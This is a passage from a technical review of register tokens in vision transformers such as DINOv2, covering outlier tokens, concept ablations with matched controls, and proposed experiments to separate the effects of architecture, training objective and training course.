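| | Parodi and colleagues | Varma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
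| Place of the replacement | After every block | Layer 8 |
| Registers replaced | All four together | One, then two, up to four |
| Mean | Separate for each layer, from 5,000 images | Not specified |
| Similarity measure | Each final patch vector against its original | Cosine similarity, tokens not specified |
| Test of task performance | Classification, correspondence, segmentation | None |

The type of mean is a strong candidate. *How Register Tokens Reshape Information Flow* reports that register 2 in this model has a cosine similarity of only 0.11 to the other registers, while theirs to one another is between 0.47 and 0.62. A mean over all four registers would therefore be a poor substitute for register 2. In the last layer, the four registers together receive 17.9% of the class token's attention, and register 2 alone receives 16.1%. Zeroing only register 2 lowered classification accuracy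 by 4.9 points, whereas zeroing any other single register lowered it by less than 0.2.

If Varma and colleagues replaced the registers with a pooled mean in numerical order, the abrupt drop at the second step could simply be the effect of register 2, and there might be no threshold. The zeroing results do show some redundancy, however, because zeroing all four registers together caused a drop of 18.9 points, while the drops from zeroing each one separately add up to only 5.2.

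The depth of the intervention could matter too. Overwriting registers after every block removes any error that later blocks add to them. Replacing them only at layer 8 lets such errors grow, but it also lets later blocks restore the missing content, so it isn't obvious which method should do more damage.

The similarity measure could also explain much of the gap. If patch vectors share a large common part, their cosine similarity stays high even when the rest of each vector changes, as with the giant model's registers. Subtracting the average vector first would then make the drop in similarity look much larger.

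One experiment could settle whether the model depends on its registers. Using the shared model and a fixed set of images, a researcher would replace each of the 15 possible combinations of the four registers, in one set of runs at layer 8 alone and in another after every block. Each combination would be replaced in three ways, with each register's own mean, the mean over all four, and registers from another image. For each of the resulting 90 runs, the researcher would record classification accuracy, as well as patch similarity with and without subtracting the average vector. This would take little compute, since Parodi and colleagues' entire study took about 12 to 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

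If only the pooled mean caused a large drop, and only in combinations that included register 2, the threshold would be an artefact. If using each register's own mean also halved the similarity when applied at layer 8, but not when applied after every block, Parodi and colleagues' method would fail to detect a real sensitivity. For now, their result is more credible because *Massive Activations* also found no harm in four sizes of DINOv2.

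### Ablating one register-only concept

None of these experiments removes an individual register-only concept and tests the model on a task that should depend on it. Recognising a dog or matching two patches requires little information about lighting or blur, so the tasks that Parodi and colleagues used could easily fail to show that the model relies on such a concept.

Rebuilding the original photograph is more demanding. Drexlin and colleagues trained a decoder on DINOv2-B's patches and registers, then changed only the registers and measured the error in structure and texture with DISTS. The error was 0.104 with the image's own registers, 0.112 with registers predicted from its own patches, 0.129 with average registers, and 0.133 with registers predicted from other images' patches. The patches could therefore supply about two-thirds of the advantage that an image's own registers have over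 average ones. In 20 selected pairs of scenes, using the other scene's registers shifted the rebuilt picture's brightness towards that scene in 19 cases and a measure of its sharpness in all 20.

Here the image-specific content clearly matters to the decoder, which receives the registers directly. But the experiment can't show whether DINOv2 itself uses that content, because it changes DINOv2's output. Testing that requires a task that uses only class and patch tokens, and an ablation early enough for attention to carry its effect to them.

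A suitable task is to predict the strength of motion blur. The researcher would train a linear probe on the class token and the average patch token, using photographs blurred by known amounts, then keep the probe fixed while removing the concept from the registers. For a lighting concept, the researcher would instead use photographs of the same scenes under different light.

The dictionary should come from the same layer as the ablation, and the concept must be register-only there. To avoid the problem of poor reconstructions, the ablation should change only the concept's own contribution. If z is the concept's code on a register, d its atom and c the replacement code, the register's vector x becomes

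x′ = x + (c − z) d

Everything else in the register stays the same, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. For a concept that is inactive on most images, c = 0 is a natural value, even though a whole vector of zeros is not. For a concept active on nearly every image, the mean code is safer. Encoding x′ again would show whether the code has changed to c, which is not certain when atoms overlap.

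The main ablation needs several matched controls:

| Change to the registers | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Remove the blur concept | The total effect |
| Remove an unrelated register-only concept of similar strength and frequency | Whether removing any register concept has this effect |
| Add a change of equal length in a shuffled direction | Whether any disturbance of this size has this effect |
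| Use the concept's code from a photograph with a different amount of blur | Whether the prediction follows the code |
| Remove the blur concept along with patch concepts for blur | Whether the patches were making up for the loss |

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) shows why the shuffled control is necessary. Kousar and Zia replaced a block's output with its mean, then compared this with a control that shuffled the coordinates of the same change, keeping its length. In MambaVision, a hybrid image model, the two changes reduced accuracy by nearly the same amount, so the damage mostly reflected how fragile the network was at that point. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, the real ablation reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one.

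The control needs more than one shuffle. In one block of another model, Swin-T, the difference between real and shuffled damage was 1.65 points with a single shuffle but 0.32 with ten. Shuffling can also do too much damage by moving large values into coordinates that are normally small. In DeiT-Small's first layer, it caused 10.1 points of damage, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. This problem is particularly likely for registers with massive activations. Flipping the signs of randomly chosen coordinates keeps every value at its usual size, but it is a weaker control because it leaves about half of the values the same as in the real ablation.

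Replacing codes with those from another image requires its own size-matched control, because it may do more damage than replacing them with the mean simply because the change is bigger. If two images' activations vary independently around the same mean, the typical distance between them is √2 times the typical distance from either to the mean.

The measure of interest is the extra error from removing the concept:

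effect = error with the concept removed − error with the matched control

A clearly positive effect on blur prediction, with no effect on recognising objects in sharp photographs, would be good evidence that the model passes this concept's content to other tokens. An effect near zero is harder to interpret. The researcher should decide in advance how small an effect counts as negligible, and check that the whole confidence interval lies below that size. Kousar and Zia did this with a margin of 0.1 points of accuracy.

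Even if a precise measurement showed that removing one concept had no effect, other concepts could hold the same information. In MambaVision, removing all blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times the total damage from removing each block alone. The final step would therefore be to simultaneously remove all register-only concepts that respond to blur, and compare the result with removing an equally large group of unrelated concepts.

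## Separating the effects of architecture and training

Unlike the class token, registers have no positional embedding and no loss acts on their outputs. There are also four of them instead of one. Any of these differences could help explain why DINOv2-B has hundreds of register-only concepts but only one class-only concept. The pattern could also be an artifact of a single training run or, as before, of the dictionary.

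In the architecture explanation, register-only concepts come from the extra tokens themselves. Each register has its own starting vector, and four registers can hold more information than one class token. If this is the main cause, the number of register-only concepts should grow with the number of registers, whichever training loss is used.

The explanation based on training objectives starts from the fact that none of DINOv2's losses apply directly to registers. Training randomly crops images and changes their colours and sharpness, so the class token's loss favours discarding information about lighting and blur. Fel and colleagues found both among the register-only concepts. If this explanation is right, applying the class token's loss to a register should remove most of its exclusive concepts, and a class token trained without that loss should gain some. The explanation works less well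 for patches, because the patch loss compares student and teacher on the same crop and so doesn't favour discarding lighting.

The third explanation is that the course of training matters most. Tokens might take on their roles late, or partly by chance, and then keep them. If so, the counts should change between checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and vary between runs that differ only in random seed.

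| Change | Architecture predicts | Objective predicts | Course of training predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More registers | More register-only concepts | Little change | No consistent change |
| Class token's loss on a register | Little change | Fewer concepts exclusive to that register | No consistent change |
| No loss on the class token | Little change | More class-only concepts | No consistent change |
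| Another random seed | Similar counts | Similar counts | Different counts |
| Early checkpoint | Pattern already present | Pattern grows as the loss takes effect | Pattern absent or different |

More than one explanation can be true. For example, a register might develop exclusive concepts only if it has both its own vector and no training target. Most of the existing evidence is also indirect, because it concerns outlier tokens rather than concepts.

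### When outlier tokens appear

Darcet and colleagues found that in DINOv2's 40-layer giant model, patch tokens with unusually large norms (lengths) separated from the other patches around layer 15 and appeared only after about a third of training. Among six model sizes from tiny to giant, only the three largest had these outliers. DINOv2's losses therefore produce outliers only when the model is large enough and trains for long enough.

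High-norm patch tokens appear late in training, which seems to favour training over architecture as the explanation, but the same patches could have held global information before their norms grew. Training a linear probe on them at each checkpoint would show whether they did.

Comparing models trained with different objectives gives some support to the idea that the objective affects whether outliers occur. Outliers occur at the base size in DeiT-III, which learns from labels, and in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP that learns from captions. They do not occur in a large masked autoencoder (MAE), a vision transformer that learns to fill in missing pixels. Darcet and colleagues suggest that this is because MAE's loss is purely local. If so, a large vision transformer develops outliers only when its training encourages it to gather global information. But MAE's features reach only 75% accuracy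 on ImageNet, so the model may have little global information to store. Darcet and colleagues could not fully determine which aspects of training cause outliers.

The difference in outliers between DINO and its successor, DINOv2, could be due entirely to model size. Darcet and colleagues compared the norms of a base-sized DINO with those of the giant DINOv2, and DINOv2-B has no outliers in its final layer either. DINO, which has an image-level loss but no outliers, is therefore not a clear counterexample.

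Even a small programming choice affected where outliers appeared. For small crops, DINOv2's original code shrank its 16 × 16 map of positional embeddings to 7 × 7 without antialiasing, a smoothing step. The outliers in the resulting model tended to fall in vertical stripes, and at some positions more than 20% of patches were outliers. The stripes disappeared in models trained with antialiasing. Such details could also affect where a concept appears, so its concentration at certain positions does not necessarily serve a function.

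### Outliers in other architectures

Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated these tests in 2026 on a wider range of models. The table combines their results with those of Darcet and colleagues.

| Model | Learns from | High-norm outliers |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | Matching views of an image | No |
| DINOv2, small and base | Matching views and patches | No |
| DINOv2, large | Matching views and patches | Disputed |
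| DINOv2, giant | Matching views and patches | Yes |
| DeiT-III, small to huge | Labels | Yes |
| OpenCLIP, base to giant | Captions | Yes |
| MAE, large | Missing pixels | No |
| Swin | Labels | Yes, in clusters |
| PVT | Labels | Yes, except in the smallest model |

Size matters less in some families than in others. The base OpenCLIP model had considerably higher norms than the much larger "huge" version.

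Whether the large DINOv2 model appears to have outliers depends heavily on the measurement. Darcet and colleagues count it among the models with outliers. Baxevanakis and colleagues found patches that attracted a great deal of the class token's attention, but the map of patch norms was much cleaner. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* reports that the largest patch norms in this model fall sharply at the last layer, so norms taken one layer earlier would be a better basis for comparison.

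Swin and PVT are hierarchical transformers, which reduce the number of patches as the image passes through the network. Both develop high-norm tokens even though neither has a class token. The information in these tokens also depends on the architecture. The next table gives results for other models from the single-token ImageNet probes of Baxevanakis and colleagues. Outliers are the top 2% of tokens by norm.

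| Model | Ordinary patch (%) | Outlier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III, medium | 69.2 | 79.0 |
| OpenCLIP, base | 59.2 | 69.5 |
| Swin, small | 74.1 | 76.2 |
| PVT-b2 | 69.3 | 63.5 |

DeiT-III, Swin and PVT were all trained on ImageNet labels, yet outlier patches are ten points better than ordinary patches in DeiT-III and six points worse in PVT. Although the three training recipes differ in other ways, this difference is fairly good evidence that architecture affects which tokens hold global information.

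A classifier predicted the positions of PVT's outliers with 100% accuracy, which Baxevanakis and colleagues interpret as a division of labour in which outliers hold spatial structure. The result may have a simpler explanation, because PVT-b2's final grid has only 49 positions, so the top 2% is about one token per image. If that token were always in the same place, a classifier could predict its position perfectly without using any information in it.

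Registers may also help models that have no outliers to remove. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that the published DINOv2 models with registers were more accurate on ImageNet than those without at all four sizes, by 0.4 to 0.7 points. The small and base models, which have no outliers, gained 0.5 and 0.4 points, about as much as the giant model. Registers may not be the cause, because the models with and without them come from separate training runs. But if they are, removing outliers can't be their only benefit, and the register-only concepts in DINOv2-B need an explanation other than displaced outliers.

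### Moving outliers to an untrained token

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, by Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, tests directly whether a model needs to train with registers in order to use one. Their main experiments use a base-sized OpenCLIP model without registers, and the method has five steps:

1. Run 1,000 images through the model and record the largest patch norm after every attention layer and every MLP. In OpenCLIP, the norm jumps after the MLP in layer 6, and the class token's attention to the outliers rises immediately afterwards.
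2. Mark the outlier positions in each image, which are those where the norm exceeds a threshold (75 for OpenCLIP).
3. Take every MLP neuron in the layers before the outliers emerge and average its activation at the marked positions.
4. Keep the ten neurons with the highest averages. Jiang and colleagues call them register neurons.
5. Add a token made of zeros to the input. Whenever a register neuron is computed, copy its highest activation to the added token and set it to zero on all other tokens.

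The score in step 3 for neuron n is

score(n) = (1/M) Σ_m (1/|O_m|) Σ_{p in O_m} act_n(m, p)

where M is the number of images, O_m is the set of outlier positions in image m, and act_n(m, p) is the neuron's activation at position p. If a register neuron had activations of 0.2, 9 and 0.1 on three patches, step 5 would change them to 0, 0 and 0, and give the added token a 9.

After this change, the patches no longer had outliers. The added token had the high norm instead and received the attention that the outliers had received before. The same change did not work with ten random neurons, even when Jiang and colleagues gave them the high activations of the register neurons. The effect therefore depends on the particular directions that register neurons add to a token, not only on a large activation.

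The method also worked on the large DINOv2 model, using 45 neurons from layers up to 17 of 24. With this model, Jiang and colleagues could compare the added token with trained registers. Object discovery means locating the main object without labels, in this case in the VOC 2007 photographs.

| Large DINOv2 model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ADE20k segmentation | Object discovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
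| No registers | 86.3 | 48.2 | 32.2 |
| Four trained registers | 86.7 | 49.1 | 56.2 |
| One untrained token | 86.3 | 49.1 | 53.8 |

There is strong evidence against a version of the architecture explanation in which outliers require the register's learned starting vector. The neurons that produce outliers were already present in a model trained without registers, and they had the same effect on any token that received their activations. Whether the added token started as zeros, random numbers or the average patch made almost no difference.

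The added token also held information about the image. A linear probe on it identified ImageNet categories with 84.5% accuracy, the same as a probe on an original outlier. Accuracy was 83.1% for a trained register and 73.3% for a patch from the centre of the image. Since the added token started from zeros, it must have gained this information during the forward pass.

Even so, the model may hardly use the information in the added token. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero everywhere in OpenCLIP, without adding a token, accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then gave each attention head one extra key and value, fixed at the added token's averages over 1,000 images. These constants were enough to restore accuracy to 71.3%, which agrees with the replacement controls for DINOv2's registers.

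The number of added tokens also mattered little. Jiang and colleagues divided the register neurons among up to five added tokens and measured what the added tokens contributed to the other tokens through attention. The contribution of five tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.985 with that of one. For the four trained registers, they built a single substitute by taking the most extreme value in each coordinate. Its contribution had a cosine similarity of 0.834 with that of the four registers, so trained registers seem to do something that one large vector does not.

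None of these results measures how many concepts the added token holds. The register neurons determine which token becomes an outlier, but 45 neurons can add vectors in at most 45 dimensions. If the token also had hundreds of independent exclusive concepts, most of their content would have to come from elsewhere, mainly through attention. The cosine similarities can't be used to count concepts either, because a large component shared by all images can hide the differences between them.

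A researcher could answer the question with an SAE, without training a new vision transformer. They would add the untrained token to the large DINOv2 model, train one SAE on all its tokens, and count the concepts exclusive to the added token. DINOv2-B would not be suitable because it has no clear outliers to move. Hundreds of exclusive concepts would mean such concepts can arise without training with registers. A handful would suggest that the model has to learn to use the extra token.

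### Registers added after training

An intermediate approach adds registers to a trained model and then trains it briefly. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of the same model. The teacher stays frozen and has no registers. It processes several shifted and mirrored versions of each image, and the method moves the resulting patch vectors back to their original positions and averages them. Artefacts do not move with the image content, so averaging weakens them.

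The student receives the original image and has new registers with random starting values. It learns to reproduce the cleaned patch vectors t with its own patch vectors s:

loss = 1 − cos(s, t) + MSE(s, t)

MSE is the mean squared error. The loss compares patches only, so the registers again have no target.

Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's CLIP with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers. With one register, even the worst-matching 1% of patches came closer to the target than the median patch had in the original model. More registers improved the match further, but the gains beyond four were small. Darcet and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they trained the large DINOv2 model with 0 to 16 registers from the start. One register removed the visible artefacts and brought most of the benefit for segmentation and depth estimation, although ImageNet accuracy continued to improve with more.

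Registers can therefore acquire a role after the rest of the model has been trained, as long as the loss rewards removing some content from the patch tokens. This favours the explanation based on the training objective over the idea that roles have to form during the original training. The final version of the method doesn't isolate the effect of the registers, because it also retrains the positional embeddings, the patch embedding and the last attention layer. In some comparisons, however, only the registers were trainable, and adding more of them still helped.

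Chen and colleagues also found that artefacts need not have high norms. In DINOv2 and DFN-CLIP, a CLIP model trained on filtered data, artefacts had higher norms than the surrounding patches, but in OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP their norms were generally lower. All three CLIP models have very similar objectives, so Chen and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the course of training. The training images could also explain it.

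Their OpenCLIP result seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues, who found high-norm outliers in an OpenCLIP model of the same family. A token's norm can be high in the middle of the network and low at the end, so the disagreement may again come from measuring at different layers. A model without high norms could still store global information in its patches, and a search based on norms would miss it.

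### Object information on background patches

Registers remove the high norms but leave another anomaly. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) found the patch in each image with the highest cosine similarity to the class token, then checked whether it lay inside the annotators' box around the object. Their Point-in-Box score is the percentage of images where it did. ResNet, a convolutional network, has no class token, so they used the average over all positions instead.

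| Learns from | ResNet | Vision transformer | Vision transformer with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 68.4 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
| Matching views (DINO) | 71.1 | 45.3 | Not tested |
| Captions (OpenCLIP) | 53.9 | 39.8 | 37.6 |

In more than half of the images, the patch most similar to the transformer's class token was outside the object's bounding box, and adding registers did not improve this. Shi and colleagues then hid input patches from a base-sized model trained on labels. Hiding the 50% of patches most similar to the class token did not reduce accuracy, but hiding the 70% least similar reduced it by up to 60 points.

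Shi and colleagues hypothesize that image-level training does not require the model to keep object information in the object's patches, while attention lets it spread to the more numerous background patches. They call this lazy aggregation. The "Elsewhere" concepts in DINOv2, which activate around an animal but not on it, could be the same phenomenon in individual concepts.

This would also help explain the lack of class-only concepts, because the class token could share atoms with both background patches and the object's patches. Shi and colleagues did not train an SAE or test DINOv2 in these experiments, so the link is only a plausible guess.

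The base-sized model's Point-in-Box score rose only from about 42% to 44% while it learned to classify ImageNet. Shi and colleagues conclude that the preference for background exists from the beginning of training and that high norms are a later symptom. But a patch chosen at random would score, on average, the share of the image inside the box. If that share were around 42%, the early score would reflect no preference. Comparing each checkpoint with this baseline would show whether the preference exists from the beginning.

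Shi and colleagues changed two parts of the model to look for causes:

| Change | Point-in-Box | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, larger patches (28 instead of 16 pixels wide) | 44 → 52 | 62 → 55 |
| Small model, attention limited to nearby patches in four layers | 50.1 → 52.1 | 72.3 → 71.7 |
| Small model, attention limited to nearby patches in all layers | 50.1 → 59.8 | 72.3 → 63.9 |

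Using larger patches changed the architecture, reducing the number of patches from 196 to 64, while the loss stayed the same. The paper presents this as a test of coarse supervision because object information has fewer background patches to spread to. The attention experiment is more convincing. Local attention limits how far object information can spread, and the score rose as more layers used it. A direct test of the objective would keep the architecture fixed and add a loss for each patch.

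The proposed remedy, LaSt-ViT, changes how the model forms its summary of the image. For each coordinate, it averages only the patches whose values change least when a filter smooths their vectors. The Point-in-Box score rose from 42.7 to 55.1 for the model trained on labels and from 44.5 to 69.7 for DINO, and the high norms disappeared without registers. How a model builds its image summary can therefore also affect its patch tokens.

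### Evidence from models with registers

All four published DINOv2 models have four registers and no loss on them, yet the larger models rely more on registers. Lappe and Giese also found that, in the giant model, the registers' share of the class token's attention varied widely between images, and for some images the class token's attention to the patches was close to zero. The number of registers and the absence of a loss on them are therefore not enough to determine how a model uses them.

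DINOv3 keeps the four registers but changes the training. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, found that patch features get worse during long training runs in models with more than about 300 million parameters. Their solution, Gram anchoring, compares every pair of patches in an image. If the rows of X are the student's patch vectors, scaled to length one, and the rows of G are those of an earlier checkpoint of the teacher, the extra loss is

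L = ‖XXᵀ − GGᵀ‖²

The matrix XXᵀ contains the cosine similarity of each pair of patches. The loss is small when these similarities are close to those in the earlier model, even if every patch vector has changed. The loss does not involve the register or class tokens.

Siméoni and colleagues compared remedies for high-norm outliers in models with seven billion parameters, each trained for 150,000 steps. Value gating, which changes the attention layers instead of adding registers, left some outliers. DINOv3 uses one remedy for high-norm outliers and another for patch features that deteriorate during training, which suggests that the two problems have at least partly different causes.

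DINOv3's class token attends more to registers than DINOv2's does, but Gram anchoring may not be the reason. Parodi and colleagues point out that the two models also differ in patch size, positional encoding and distillation. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested Gram anchoring more directly and found that its effects depend on model size. In a base-sized model, Gram anchoring with a DINO checkpoint as the reference made patches much easier to match between images, but had mixed effects on how well a probe could read colour and other aspects of appearance. In a large model, the same method improved the reading of appearance in deep layers but did not consistently improve matching. Results from a single model size would therefore not be enough for a general conclusion about how the training objective affects token-exclusive concepts.

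Two newer models vary the features that the architecture and objective explanations depend on. *ViT-5* (2026), an updated vision transformer, gives its four registers a positional encoding of their own. Counting its register-only concepts could show whether such concepts depend on registers having no position. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), which processes several images of a scene together, uses registers to pass information between the images and keeps their outputs for later tasks. If the objective explanation is right, its register concepts should describe what the images have in common. Both models differ from DINOv2 in many other ways, so comparing counts would not be decisive.

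### An experiment to separate the explanations

Darcet and colleagues tracked norms during training, and Shi and colleagues tracked the Point-in-Box score. Fel and colleagues measured concept footprints, but only in a finished model. Varma and colleagues came closest to comparing concepts on outliers and registers, but they also used finished models. None of the studies described above tracked concept footprints across training checkpoints.

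A suitable experiment would train the same base-sized model several times with the DINOv2 method, on the same images and without distillation. Distillation would complicate the result, because the teacher's tokens already have settled roles. There would be five versions:

| Version | Registers | Loss on registers | Loss on class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | None | Yes |
| Few registers | 1 | None | Yes |
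| Many registers | 8 | None | Yes |
| Register with a target | 4 | Class token's loss, on one register | Yes |
| Free class token | 4 | None | No |

Putting the loss on only one of the four registers leaves the other three as controls within the same model. All four share the same weights, training images and dictionary, so a difference between the register with the loss and the others would be hard to attribute to anything but the loss. Registers do differ somewhat without it, however. Darcet and colleagues saw one register attend more to the edges of images than the others did. Choosing a different register for the loss in each run would prevent such differences from biasing the result.

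To train a version with no loss applied directly to the class token, the researcher should apply the image-level loss and the KoLeo regulariser to the average of the patch tokens instead. Deleting the image-level loss would leave only the patch loss, and the model might learn far less about whole images. With the loss moved, the class token would differ from the four registers only in its positional embedding. If it still had only one exclusive concept while the registers had hundreds, that would be strong evidence against the explanation that the training objective causes the difference.

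Each version should be trained with at least three random seeds, for a total of 15 runs. Saving six checkpoints per run, for example at the start and after 5%, 20%, 35%, 60% and 100% of training, would give 90 sets of activations. The 20% and 35% checkpoints would fall on either side of the point where outliers appeared in the giant model.

For each run, the researcher would train one SAE on tokens taken from just before the last attention layer at all six checkpoints. Every atom would then have a footprint at every checkpoint, which could reveal, for example, a blur concept that fires on patches and registers early in training and only on registers later.

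A shared dictionary can be misleading because a concept's direction can rotate during training. The SAE might use one atom for blur at 20% of training and another at 100%, and the concept would seem to vanish and be replaced. Also training a separate SAE on each checkpoint would reveal this. If the separate SAEs found similar numbers of exclusive concepts, rotation could not explain a trend in the shared dictionary.

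Separate training runs can't share the dictionary. Two models that start from different random weights may represent the same property in unrelated directions, so an SAE trained on both would mostly learn atoms specific to one model or the other. Comparisons between runs should use the number of exclusive concepts and their activation on a common set of test images, not the atoms' directions.

The SAE should receive one class token, one random register token and one random patch token per image, because otherwise the version with eight registers would supply eight times as many register tokens as the version with one. Each run also needs a second SAE trained with a different seed and, given Delisle and Tan's results, a repeat of the count without the dominant direction.

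The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how the results would distinguish between the explanations. Each cell lists the number of register-only concepts, then the number of class-only concepts, at the end of training.

| Version | If architecture decides | If the objective decides |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 400, 1 | 400, 1 |
| One register | 100, 1 | 400, 1 |
| Eight registers | 800, 1 | 400, 1 |
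| One register with a target | 400, 1 | 400, 1, with almost none on the register with a target |
| Free class token | 400, 1 | 400, 100 or more |

The total for the version with a target might not fall, because the three free registers could take over the content of the fourth. The count for each register is therefore more informative than the total. A property that appears on several registers should count only once.

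If the course of training determines the number of concepts, that number should vary as much between seeds as between versions. Three seeds per version are enough to detect only large effects. If the number varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 40, the difference between the averages of two versions would have a standard error of 40 × √(2/3), or about 33, and would have to exceed about 90 concepts to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With five seeds, this threshold would fall to about 58. The predicted changes from 400 to 100 or 800 would be easy to detect with three or five seeds, but a change from 400 to 350 would not.

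Model size could also affect the results, because a base-sized DINOv2 model may have no outliers for registers to replace. It would therefore be worth repeating at least the standard version and the free class token version at the large size. If the training objective explained the results at only one size, size would also be part of the explanation.

A pilot study using Chen and colleagues' method would need less compute, because the method retrains only a small part of an existing model. A researcher could add 1, 4 or 8 registers to the same DINOv2 model, with and without a loss on one of them, and count the exclusive concepts in each version. This would test the effects of the number of registers and of the added loss without repeating the original training, but it could not show how the class token and the patches came to share their concepts.
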